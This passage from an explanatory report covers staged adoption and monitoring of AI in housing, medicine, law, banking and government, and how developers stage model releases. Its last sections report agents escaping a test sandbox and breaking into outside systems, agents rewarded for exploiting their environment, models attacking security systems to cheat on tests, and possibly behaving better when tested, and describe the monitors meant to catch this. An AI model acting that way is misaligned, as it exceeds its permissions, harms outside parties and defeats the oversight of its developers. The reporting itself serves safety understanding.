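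These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors often cluster. In California's records of self-driving cars, Pan and colleagues found that monthly disengagements varied about twice as much as a simple chance model predicts for Waymo, and three times as much for Pony AI. After they accounted for this extra variation, a slight improvement in Waymo's rate over time was no longer distinguishable from no change. Similarly, one smudged batch of scans could cause four errors in a week at the housing office. The office should expect more alarms than the table predicts, and adjust its limits after a few months of its own data.

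An average can also hide a serious fault in one kind of file. El Arab and colleagues cite a study by Kore and colleagues in which clinically meaningful changes in the data left overall performance looking much the same. If the system starts to lose one in five doctors' letters, and 5% of files contain such a letter, the overall error rate rises only from 1% to 2%, and the weekly rule takes seven weeks to detect the rise.

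Checking a separate weekly sample of 20 files with doctors' letters would detect a rise in lost letters much sooner. If the system normally loses one letter in 50, an alarm set at three or more lost letters in the sample would go off falsely in under 1% of weeks. The alarm would go off in 79% of weeks if the system started losing one letter in five.

### When a success looks like a failure

Acting on a prediction can make it look wrong, so a successful programme can set off an alarm. Suppose the AI that predicts which tenants will fall into arrears flags 100 tenants, and 60 of them would fall behind without help. If debt advisers prevent half of those cases, the share of correct flags drops from 60% to 30%.

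A false alarm of this kind can do harm if the office responds by retraining the model. The new data include tenants who showed all the signs of trouble but paid on time, so the retrained model may rate them as safe and stop flagging them. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes the same failure in a sepsis model that prompted early treatment. El Arab and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which monitoring that accounted for this feedback could avoid harmful retraining.

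The most reliable remedy is a comparison group. If the advisers have time for only 80 of the 100 flagged tenants, the office can choose the 80 at random. About 60% of the other 20 should fall behind if the flags are still as accurate as before, while a rate of only 30% would mean the model has drifted. The office would have to pool several months of results, because 20 tenants are too few to tell these cases apart reliably: 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

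Poursoltan and colleagues list weaker designs that need no lottery, for cases where withholding help would be wrong. An organisation can introduce the help in stages across branches, or compare people who scored just above the threshold for help with people who scored just below it. Both designs estimate what the help achieved, which the office needs to know before it blames the model.

A system can remain accurate but stop being useful, for example because clinicians have changed their routines and no longer act on its alerts. The housing office should track the length of the queue and the number of successful appeals as well as the error rate. If the summaries are still accurate but the queue has returned to its old length, the office is paying for a system that no longer helps.

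### Which changes need a new test

Change control is meant to test changes before they take effect, whereas monitoring finds them after they have begun to do damage. Pan and colleagues want organisations to document every change to a model, its instructions, its tools or the workflow around it, and to retest whatever the change affects. The amount of retesting depends on how far the effects can spread.

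| Change in the housing office | Retest |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model, the office uses summaries for a new kind of decision, or the system gains the power to send letters | Full: a new silent trial, then the gates again |
| The office buys a scanner, redesigns a form or updates the software that fetches files | Partial: the kinds of file that the change touches, and a small random sample of the rest |
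| The supplier moves the same version to a faster server | A few familiar files, to confirm that nothing else has changed |

New instructions to the model are hard to classify as minor or major changes. An instruction that seems to affect only layout, such as "Keep every summary to one page", forces the system to leave something out, perhaps the doctor's letter. An edit that affects every summary deserves a full retest unless the office can show that its effect is narrow. Systems that store memories or learn from use also change without anybody deciding to update them. Pan and colleagues would treat each retained change as a new version and requalify it.

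Retesting everything from the start would discourage useful repairs, including repairs to safety faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried to reduce that burden for medical devices with predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer asks for approval of future changes along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, assess their impact, and explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application.

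A company that sells software for reading X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from additional brands of scanner. The plan would name the test images and the minimum score a retrained version must reach before it could go to hospitals. The plan could not cover using the software to look for a different disease, because changes must stay within the device's intended use, as the trade publication Healthcare Dive explains. It adds that FDA has already authorised such plans through each of its main approval routes. FDA's guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and when a change still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

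Under this arrangement, the FDA reviews the test in advance and the manufacturer then runs it, so the regulator judges the method instead of the result. That is reasonable for changes whose effects people can foresee, but much less so for a general-purpose model whose successor may differ in ways nobody has listed.

The housing office could write a small version of such a plan into its contract. The supplier could update the system without asking if the new version makes no more serious errors than the approved one on a set of files that the office doesn't share. Any new tool or permission would need the office's consent. The office should always compare new versions with the approved version, not with the latest one. Otherwise, if each update may be half a percentage point worse than the one before, five updates can add 2.5 points to the error rate.

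### Monitoring under Article 72

One office may see a lost letter every few weeks and dismiss it. A supplier with 40 such customers could see a pattern, provided that they report both their errors and their total number of summaries. Article 72 of the EU AI Act relies on this advantage by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the risks. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, from adopters or other sources, and use them to check that the system still complies with the Act. The monitoring plan is part of the system's technical documentation.

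Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, notes that the Commission's proposal to delay the high-risk rules covered only Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, of the Act. Those sections contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and adopters. Article 72, on monitoring, is in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert therefore lists monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents as applicable since 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. But the technical requirements for these products start only in August 2028, so it is unclear what a provider has to check compliance against until then.

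The Commission also proposed to stop prescribing a uniform monitoring plan, according to the Council of the EU. Providers could then fit their plans to their products, but the plans would be harder to compare.

Article 72 would not replace the housing office's own monitoring, even if the summariser counted as high-risk. The supplier can't know that a family lost its transfer because of a missing letter unless the office finds out and reports it. Adopters have their own duties under the Act, such as watching how a system operates and suspending it if it appears dangerous, but these are among the postponed rules. Until they apply, the office needs a contract that sets out who reports what, how fast, and who may switch the system off.

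### What hospitals actually do

There is plenty of guidance on monitoring but little evidence about it. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and selected their 18 studies from 628 records. They report that direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice remains limited. Very few studies compare ways of monitoring or responding. The direct evidence comes mostly from high-income countries and disproportionately from radiology.

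A few of the studies describe monitoring in practice. Cook and colleagues describe a radiology service that tracked how often staff used its AI and how often images failed to reach it, then changed the routing rules and replaced a model. Thomas and colleagues describe a service in which consultants gave images a second reading, looked for patients who came back, and traced the causes of missed findings. These examples show that monitoring can lead to repairs, but they can't show how much harm it prevents.

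The review may understate what hospitals do, because it left out internal reports, regulators' databases and non-English papers, and hospitals have little reason to publish their weekly checks. It also found that organisations differed greatly in capacity, and that staffing, contracts and data links were among the obstacles. A small housing office would have the same difficulties, so checking 30 summaries every week may be more realistic than a dashboard nobody has time to read, though it will find faults more slowly.

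### A fallback that staff can still operate

An alert is useful only if the office can act on it and still do its work. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* recommends alerts when live results differ from those before launch, procedures to bypass or deactivate the system, and backups that keep the service running. It also lists the loss of human skills and difficulty returning to manual work among the possible impacts of AI.

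Suppose the office switches off all the summaries. Reading every file in full takes 333 hours a week, but the office can find only 200. Caseworkers can then read 600 files a week, and the backlog grows by 400 a week. Managers should decide beforehand which files to read first, probably evictions and urgent medical transfers, and which can wait.

A second AI supplier is a weaker backup than it looks if both products run on the same underlying model, because one outage or bad update could disable both. Caseworkers reading the files themselves are slower but fail for different reasons. They need practice, though, because after two years of working from summaries they may have lost the habit of reading whole files. The office could switch the system off for one unannounced day each quarter, count how many files the caseworkers get through, and check their notes for serious errors. This would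 reveal a shortfall, such as caseworkers getting through only half the files the plan assumes, while the office can still turn the system back on.

Some systems should not be put back into use. Poursoltan and colleagues include refining, narrowing, suspending and decommissioning a system among the normal responses to monitoring results. The housing office might retire the summaries because the supplier has stopped maintaining the approved version, because repairs keep failing, or because checking the summaries takes more hours than they save. It helps to write these conditions down at the start, before anyone's career depends on the project.

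When the office retires the system, it also has to withdraw the system's access to tenants' files, get the supplier to return or delete its copies, and keep the logs for as long as tenants can appeal. Old summaries remain in the case files, where a caseworker may rely on one years later, so the office should label them as AI-written. If it retired the system because of a fault, it should also reread the files behind any decision it can still reverse.

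## Staged adoption in medicine, law, banking and government

The housing office follows the five steps voluntarily. For other organisations, some steps are legal requirements, which a court or regulator can enforce. Others are professional duties, and a licensing body can discipline a doctor or lawyer who neglects them. The rest are voluntary, as is most official guidance. The table groups the steps by these three categories for the United States in December 2026.

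| Step | Hospital using an approved AI device | Law firm | Large bank | Federal agency, high-impact use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Law for the manufacturer, voluntary for the hospital | Professional duty | Voluntary guidance | Binding policy |
| Assess reliability | Law for the manufacturer, voluntary for the hospital | Professional duty, stricter for riskier tasks | Voluntary guidance | Binding policy |
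| Disclose | Law for the device's labelling, and in some states for telling patients | Professional duty in some situations, and an order from some judges | Law on giving reasons for refusing credit, otherwise mostly voluntary | Binding policy |
| Add human checks | Professional duty of the clinician | Professional duty, and a court rule for filings | Voluntary guidance | Binding policy |
| Keep control | Law on reporting serious harm, otherwise mostly voluntary | Professional duty to supervise | Voluntary guidance | Binding policy |
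| Who checks | The FDA checks the device, and the hospital checks its own use | Judges, opposing lawyers and bar authorities | The bank's validators, then government examiners | The agency's chief AI officer and the White House budget office |

"Binding policy" means a White House instruction that agencies must follow but that the public generally can't enforce in court.

Where a rule requires testing, it still takes evidence such as an inspection to show that the testing was done. Showing that the testing reduced harm requires comparing outcomes with and without it, and such comparisons seem to be rare in all four fields.

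### Medicine: approving a device and deciding to use it

A regulator approves a medical device for a stated purpose, such as finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. A hospital still has to decide whether to use the device on its own patients, with its own cameras and staff, and no American regulator routinely reviews that decision. The hospital must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but no general rule requires it to run a silent trial before using an approved product.

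Whether patients must be told about AI use depends on the state. Since 2025, California has required clinics to label any message that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The exemption lets a human check replace disclosure, so its value to patients depends on how many errors the reviewer catches.

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined how much evidence a hospital can find before buying an AI product that interprets eye images. The researchers searched for every such product approved in the EU, Australia or the United States and found 36. They found no peer-reviewed study of how well the product worked for seven of these (19%), and only one study each for another eight.

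The manufacturers of those seven may have unpublished evidence, and regulators may have seen it. But of the regulators in the review, only the FDA published summaries of the main trials behind its approvals. It had approved just three of the products, while 35 had approval in the EU, so most buyers had to ask the manufacturer for evidence.

The published studies have weaknesses too. Only 50 of the 131 (38%) were independent of the manufacturer, which had funded the others, employed some of their researchers, or both. Only 35 studies reported which version of the model they had tested, so a hospital often can't tell whether it is buying the same one. Researchers recorded patients' ages in about half of the 192 datasets and their ethnicity in about a fifth, so a hospital can't easily judge whether the patients resembled its own.

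The AI affected patients' care in only 11 studies, and only one of those was a randomised trial. The 11 studies covered seven products, all of which screen for diabetic eye disease. All 36 products had approval and 29 had some published evidence of performance, but only these seven had a published study of what happened when staff acted on the results. Two of the seven have been part of the national screening services in Scotland and Portugal for over a decade. Their long use shows that they can work in routine care, but not how patients would have fared without them.

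EU approval also involves different amounts of outside checking. Manufacturers can generally certify their own ordinary class I devices, the lowest-risk class, while higher classes need an outside body. Ten of the 35 products with EU approval were in class I. One of them, DeepDee, looks for diabetic eye disease, macular degeneration and glaucoma, and Ong and colleagues found no published evidence for it. RetCAD, which was in class IIa, looks for the same three diseases and grades the severity of two of them. A hospital that sees the EU mark on both products therefore needs to ask who checked each one.

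### What hospital frameworks add

A hospital that wants to stage its own adoption of AI has many frameworks to choose from. For *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* (2023), van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues searched five databases in 2022 and found 20 frameworks, including Park and colleagues' phases modelled on drug trials. Five of the 20 came with no account of how they were developed. The general frameworks organised by stage had between three and seven stages.

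The researchers built their own framework, SALIENT, from an older model of how medical software moves from the laboratory into use, and from the standards that medical journals use for reporting AI research. It has five stages, and each one brings more of the system into use:

| Stage | Parts of the system in use |
|---|---|
| 1. Definition | None yet: the team defines the problem and the intended use |
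| 2. Retrospective study | The model, on stored data |
| 3. Silent study | The model and the live data feed |
| 4. Pilot | The model, the data feed, the screens that clinicians see, and their new way of working |
| 5. Large trial or general use | All of these, revised after the pilot |

Testing a system on stored data, then in a silent trial, then in a pilot helps a team locate a fault. The kidney model in Toronto did well on stored images but failed in its silent trial, when it first ran on newly collected ones. A system that passes the silent trial but performs poorly in the pilot more likely has a problem with its interface or with how staff use it.

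van der Vegt and colleagues then compared a first version of SALIENT with the 247 stages and themes in the other 20 frameworks. It fully covered only 37% of them. Among the missing items were who is legally responsible for a decision, who has the authority to approve the system, and how to detect drift, all of which they added. The gap suggests that a hospital can follow every standard for publishing AI research and still be unprepared to run the system.

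A companion study by the same team checked SALIENT against published accounts of sepsis-prediction systems in hospitals and found that it covered every stage and component those accounts described. This is evidence that SALIENT is fairly complete, but not that hospitals that follow it harm fewer patients.

The number of frameworks has grown since then, but *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, 2026) reviewed 46 and found that 88% were still aimed at research use. Only 11.4% met the review's standard for rigour, which required testing on independent outside data and attention to how the studies had selected patients, and 24.4% addressed human oversight. Most frameworks will therefore probably give a hospital more help with measuring a model than with deciding who should check its output.

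### Law: duties that depend on one another

In July 2024, the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. It applied duties that lawyers already had:

- Competence: a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do, though not an expert's knowledge, and has to keep it up to date.
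- Verification: a lawyer must check the output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task.
- Communication: a lawyer must tell clients about the use of AI if they ask, or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case. Before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its users, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a standard clause in the contract is not enough.
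- Supervision: managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make sure that lawyers and other staff have training and follow the rules.

Each duty depends on the others. A lawyer who doesn't know that chatbots can invent court decisions has no reason to look up the ones a chatbot cites, and can't warn a client about the risk. A partner who signs a junior colleague's draft needs to know whether AI wrote any of it and, if so, how the colleague checked that part.

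The opinion also allows a simple form of staged adoption. A lawyer who wants AI to summarise a large set of contracts can first test it on some of them by reading those in full and comparing them with the summaries. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read all the others.

The opinion doesn't say how large the sample should be. Suppose a lawyer has AI summaries of 1,000 contracts, checks 50 chosen at random and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be nearly 6%, or about 55 of the 950 unchecked summaries. That rate may be acceptable for sorting contracts by date, but not for telling a buyer that none of them contains a penalty clause.

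ABA opinions are advisory, but the duties they describe bind lawyers through each state's own rules, which the state's highest court usually adopts and bar authorities enforce. A lawyer who signs a filing in a federal civil case also certifies, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. Some judges also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed such a certificate in 2023 but decided against it in 2024.

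Law has a stronger outside check than the other fields, because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up citations and can usually do so in minutes. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the airline's lawyers could not find several decisions the other side had cited, because ChatGPT had invented them. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers responsible and their firm. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring such citations enough, so she publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case.

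The firm in the Alabama case had a policy on AI and had warned its lawyers about invented citations. One partner pasted in ChatGPT's citations anyway, and nobody checked them before filing. The judge did not punish the firm, which is fair if it took reasonable care, but the policy didn't keep the false citations out of court. England's High Court said in *Ayinde* (2025) that guidance alone was not enough and that leaders of the profession had to make sure lawyers followed it.

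The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving material that AI invented. It had more than 500 entries by late 2025, which shows that verification often fails. But nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so we can't use the database to work out the rate of invented citations or whether Opinion 512 has lowered it. Many entries also involve people who represent themselves, and the professional rules for lawyers don't cover them.

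### Banking: validation by people who didn't build the model

Banks were using statistical models for lending long before generative AI, and in 2011 US regulators published SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of using models. It recommended that the people who validate a model have no role in developing or using it and no stake in whether it passes.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. Two other bank regulators issued it jointly with the Federal Reserve, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Validation still has three parts. Suppose a bank has a model that predicts which borrowers will default:

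- Conceptual soundness: validators examine the design, the data and the assumptions, such as whether loans from a boom can predict defaults in a recession.
- Outcomes analysis: they compare predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 4% did, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild it.
- Ongoing monitoring: they check whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

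The guidance also keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts. They need enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it fixed.

A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, the guidance advises it to tell the people concerned about the model's limits and to consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Such a restriction resembles the capped stage at Recidiviz, except that the bank would impose it because the model has not yet been validated, whereas Recidiviz's cap followed a passed test.

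The new version is looser than the old one in some respects. It bases the quality of validation on how rigorous the review is, rather than on where the reviewers sit in the bank's organisation. This is partly reasonable, because a separate department can be careless too. However, the change may make it easier for a bank to justify using validators who report to the same manager as the developers. The guidance also says that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

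The Federal Reserve also left generative AI and AI agents out of its guidance because they are new and changing fast. As a result, the detailed guidance on validation covers a bank's old model for predicting loan defaults but not an assistant that summarises loan applications. The bank's general risk management is supposed to determine the controls for such tools. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use AI.

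### The 2026 framework for generative AI in banks

The OCC partly filled the gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the federal government's new term for AI. It covers 16 topics under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't intend it as a compulsory self-assessment for banks. Banks can still use it to see what examiners are likely to ask.

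The OCC's framework bases the level of caution mainly on what a system can do and how much freedom it has. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes four illustrative tiers. The lowest covers tools that people fully control and that handle no sensitive data, and the highest covers systems that act partly or wholly without people and could do serious financial harm. A simple program that can move customers' money may therefore need more caution than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

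For systems with serious consequences, examiners may look at whether the people in charge have the information, authority and practical ability to step in. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that the OCC recognises a single validation may not be enough when outputs vary from run to run or a supplier changes the model. The housing office reached the same conclusion about its own supplier.

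Other American regulators are moving in the same direction. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners inspecting AI. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that federal regulators have been asking banks what limits they place on AI agents and how they would shut one down.

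Supervisors also have to avoid discouraging careful trials. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, has asked the public how its examiners can tell controlled experiments from unsafe adoption, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Gates could partly address this. An examiner can ask for the standard the bank set before the trial, the limit on the system's use, and the name of the person who can stop it. If a bank has none of these, it is hard to tell its trial from adoption without safeguards.

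### What nine financial firms said

McGee (2024), in *Approaching Emergent Risks*, interviewed one person from each of nine UK financial firms between June and August 2023. One firm had avoided AI. Four had added it to existing systems, mostly models for investment decisions, without changing their risk procedures. The other four used it for new purposes, such as summarising calls or auditing financial advice, and had changed their procedures, for example by adding human checks and plans for system failure.

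The firms relied mainly on testing and human oversight. At two of them, several people tested each model in different software before use. One interviewee wanted a closed environment to try out tools such as ChatGPT before using them with internal data. The firms were also reluctant to use AI that acted without human involvement or whose output could reach clients unchecked.

Interviewees at these firms expected human oversight to catch errors and bias, compensate for models that nobody could fully explain, and reduce the harm from poor data. One said it lessened the need for contingency plans, which is risky reasoning because a reviewer can't keep a service running when the system is down. Four of the nine acknowledged that a convincing but wrong output can fool a reviewer. One of these four, an investment manager, also said he wasn't very worried about AI-generated trades because a human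 would catch and override the bad ones.

He may have been right about his firm, but the study can't confirm it. McGee doesn't report what share of errors the checks caught, and the firms that had adapted their procedures had no numerical measures of AI risk. None of the interviewees worked in a risk team, and they may have kept quiet about failures. The interviews also took place before AI agents became common. The interviews are good evidence that firms said they used testing and human checks, but not of how much harm either prevented.

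### Government: minimum practices and waivers

US federal agencies have the most complete set of compulsory steps among the four fields. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to housing and other services. Agencies that use it must follow seven minimum practices:

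- test the system before use, in conditions that reflect the real task
- assess its likely impact, including an internal review by someone who did not help to develop it
- monitor its performance and any harm it does
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and a way to step in
- give the people affected a way to appeal or get a remedy
- consult users and the public.

An agency that can't see inside a supplier's model must test it in other ways, such as sending it queries and examining the answers. The government practices closely match the five steps and add a right to challenge the result, which none of the other three fields requires as broadly.

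Much depends on which uses an agency classifies as high-impact. If the housing office were a federal agency, it could reasonably argue that the AI summary was not a principal basis for an eviction if its caseworkers read every file in full, but not if they read only the summary. A written procedure for reading whole files might therefore keep the system out of the high-impact category even if caseworkers had no time to follow it.

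Agencies had until April 2026 to put the practices in place, and they have to stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet them unless it has a waiver. By that month, they had reported 3,611 uses of AI and classified 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact. The figures don't show how many of the 445 had passed a meaningful test, or whether any of the other 3,166 should also have been classified as high-impact.

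An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must explain the decision in writing, track the waiver and report it to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. Some flexibility makes sense, for instance when a delay would leave people without an emergency service. But the officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and so has a reason to want the system in use.

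Small pilots can also be exempt if the chief AI officer approves and tracks them and, where possible, people can choose whether to take part. This helps agencies gather evidence before they commit to a system. However, capping a pilot's size limits how many people it can harm, but not how badly. A pilot on 50 eviction files could still lead to a family losing its home, so the office would be wiser to start with a silent trial than to rely on the exemption.

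The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* lets each organisation's leaders set their own risk appetite, so two departments could reach different decisions about the same system. The American list sets a minimum that an agency can't lower just because its leaders are willing to take more risk. The British method adapts more easily to small uses, but the toolkit is guidance, and a department under pressure can accept a high risk score. Disclosure is stricter in Britain's central government, where departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public.

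### When the EU's high-risk rules will apply

The EU AI Act will turn many voluntary steps into legal duties, including instructions for adopters under Article 13 and human oversight under Article 14. It entered into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
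| 2 August 2026 | Most of the duties under Article 50 to disclose AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that score borrowers, help to decide on public benefits or help judges to apply the law |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The last two dates were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The EU postponed them largely because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

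The rules will also leave some systems out. A medical device counts as high-risk only if an outside body has to assess it, so the class I eye products wouldn't qualify unless they move up a class. The high-risk list includes tools that help judges research the law but not the same kind of tools in law firms, where the main safeguard is the lawyer's professional duties.

The housing summaries are a borderline case. AI that helps decide who gets essential public assistance is on the high-risk list, but the Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work and pose no significant risk, as long as they don't profile people. A supplier could call a summary preparatory work, but that is hard to defend if the caseworker reads only the summary and it leaves out the letter that would have decided the case.

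High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. A private hospital or bank that buys a system in 2026 could therefore still be using it in 2030 without its design ever having had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. If the buyer wants the test results, the instructions and a way to stop the system, it should require them in the contract.

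## How AI developers stage releases and their own use

Unlike the housing office, the company that builds a model can't limit it to one task and one group of users. Its customers may use the same model to write software, ask for medical advice or plan a fraud. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* therefore says decision-makers should consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. It adds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

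Misuse also matters more at a developer's scale. If a model has 100 million users and one in a million wants to attack a computer network, the developer has 100 would-be attackers among its customers.

A model can do harm before it has any customers. Unlike a silent trial of summaries, training or testing an agent usually means letting it act, with tools and some access to computers. Withholding the model from the public doesn't protect outsiders if it can reach their systems from inside the company.

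### From internal use to published weights

Developers can widen access in stages, though they often skip or combine some of them.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can newly learn | How it can go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff and automated systems | How the model behaves in long, real tasks | Pause access the same day |
| Selected outside testers | Government institutes and specialist firms | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards that staff missed | End the testers' access |
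| Limited customers | Approved organisations | Whether the safeguards interrupt legitimate work | Withdraw the model or some of its features |
| General access | Anyone who signs up or pays | Rare failures and new kinds of misuse | Withdraw it, at a cost to customers who rely on it |
| Published weights | Anyone who can download and run it | Only what users choose to report | None, because the developer can't recall copies |

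Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without the developer. In an early staged release, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published the largest version's weights 264 days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model only 11 days after opening access through its own servers. That left little time to discover misuse before the release became irreversible. However, many people who can download the model can't use it, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it.

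### What internal use revealed at OpenAI

Internal use can reveal failures that a developer's tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. A limited number of staff were using it when OpenAI noticed new kinds of failure and paused their access. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, improved the model's training, and made it easier for users to see and control what the model was doing. It also began monitoring whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access.

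Longer tasks give a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of taking an unauthorised action at each step, it would do so in about 1% of ten-step tasks but 63% of thousand-step tasks. A developer that tested only short tasks could easily miss the problem. Monitoring the whole sequence helps because steps that look harmless separately can add up to a breach.

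OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can reveal every behaviour in advance, so a developer also needs close monitoring and a way to pause or roll back access. The pause is a good example of a rollback during internal use. But staff found the failures only after running the model on real work, so internal use needs its own safeguards from the start.

### Why testing needs precautions

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models lacked their usual guardrails because OpenAI had meant them to stay in an isolated environment. Evaluators often remove safeguards to see what a model could do without them, so a model may be most dangerous during testing.

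Training can also encourage the behaviour that testers later see. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when their tools didn't work, and training sometimes rewarded them for it.

Having an outside organisation run the tests doesn't remove the danger. OpenAI has also disclosed incidents during evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had allowed internet access on purpose, and by the security firm Irregular, whose test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. A developer that shares a model with outside testers therefore has to check how they isolate the model, as well as whether they can be trusted.

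### GPT-6 Astra: from warning to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) says that the framework requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, and calls for development to stop until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

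On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model was Critical. As a precaution, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

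OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. The company also said that automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

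The rule makes stopping the default when the evidence is unclear, but following it costs money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, so a developer that skipped monitoring could run more experiments on the same budget.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the safeguards have to protect against both attackers using the model and the model taking unauthorised actions itself. In tests with prompts designed to bypass restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

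The remaining 8.5% of requests get through. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to look for misuse and sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

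OpenAI restricted which features it released as well as who could use them. It gave Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first and planned wider access for defenders later. The general version went to selected organisations on 3 September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying users would get it "in the coming days". A stage that lasts only days can reveal common problems but is unlikely to reveal rare ones.

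The safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users may have to review a flagged action, while a task that other companies' software runs through the API will stop. If the housing office's supplier switched to Astra, an overnight batch of summaries could stop partway through. The office would need to find the files without summaries and have caseworkers read them.

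### GPT-6.1 Astra and the releases that followed

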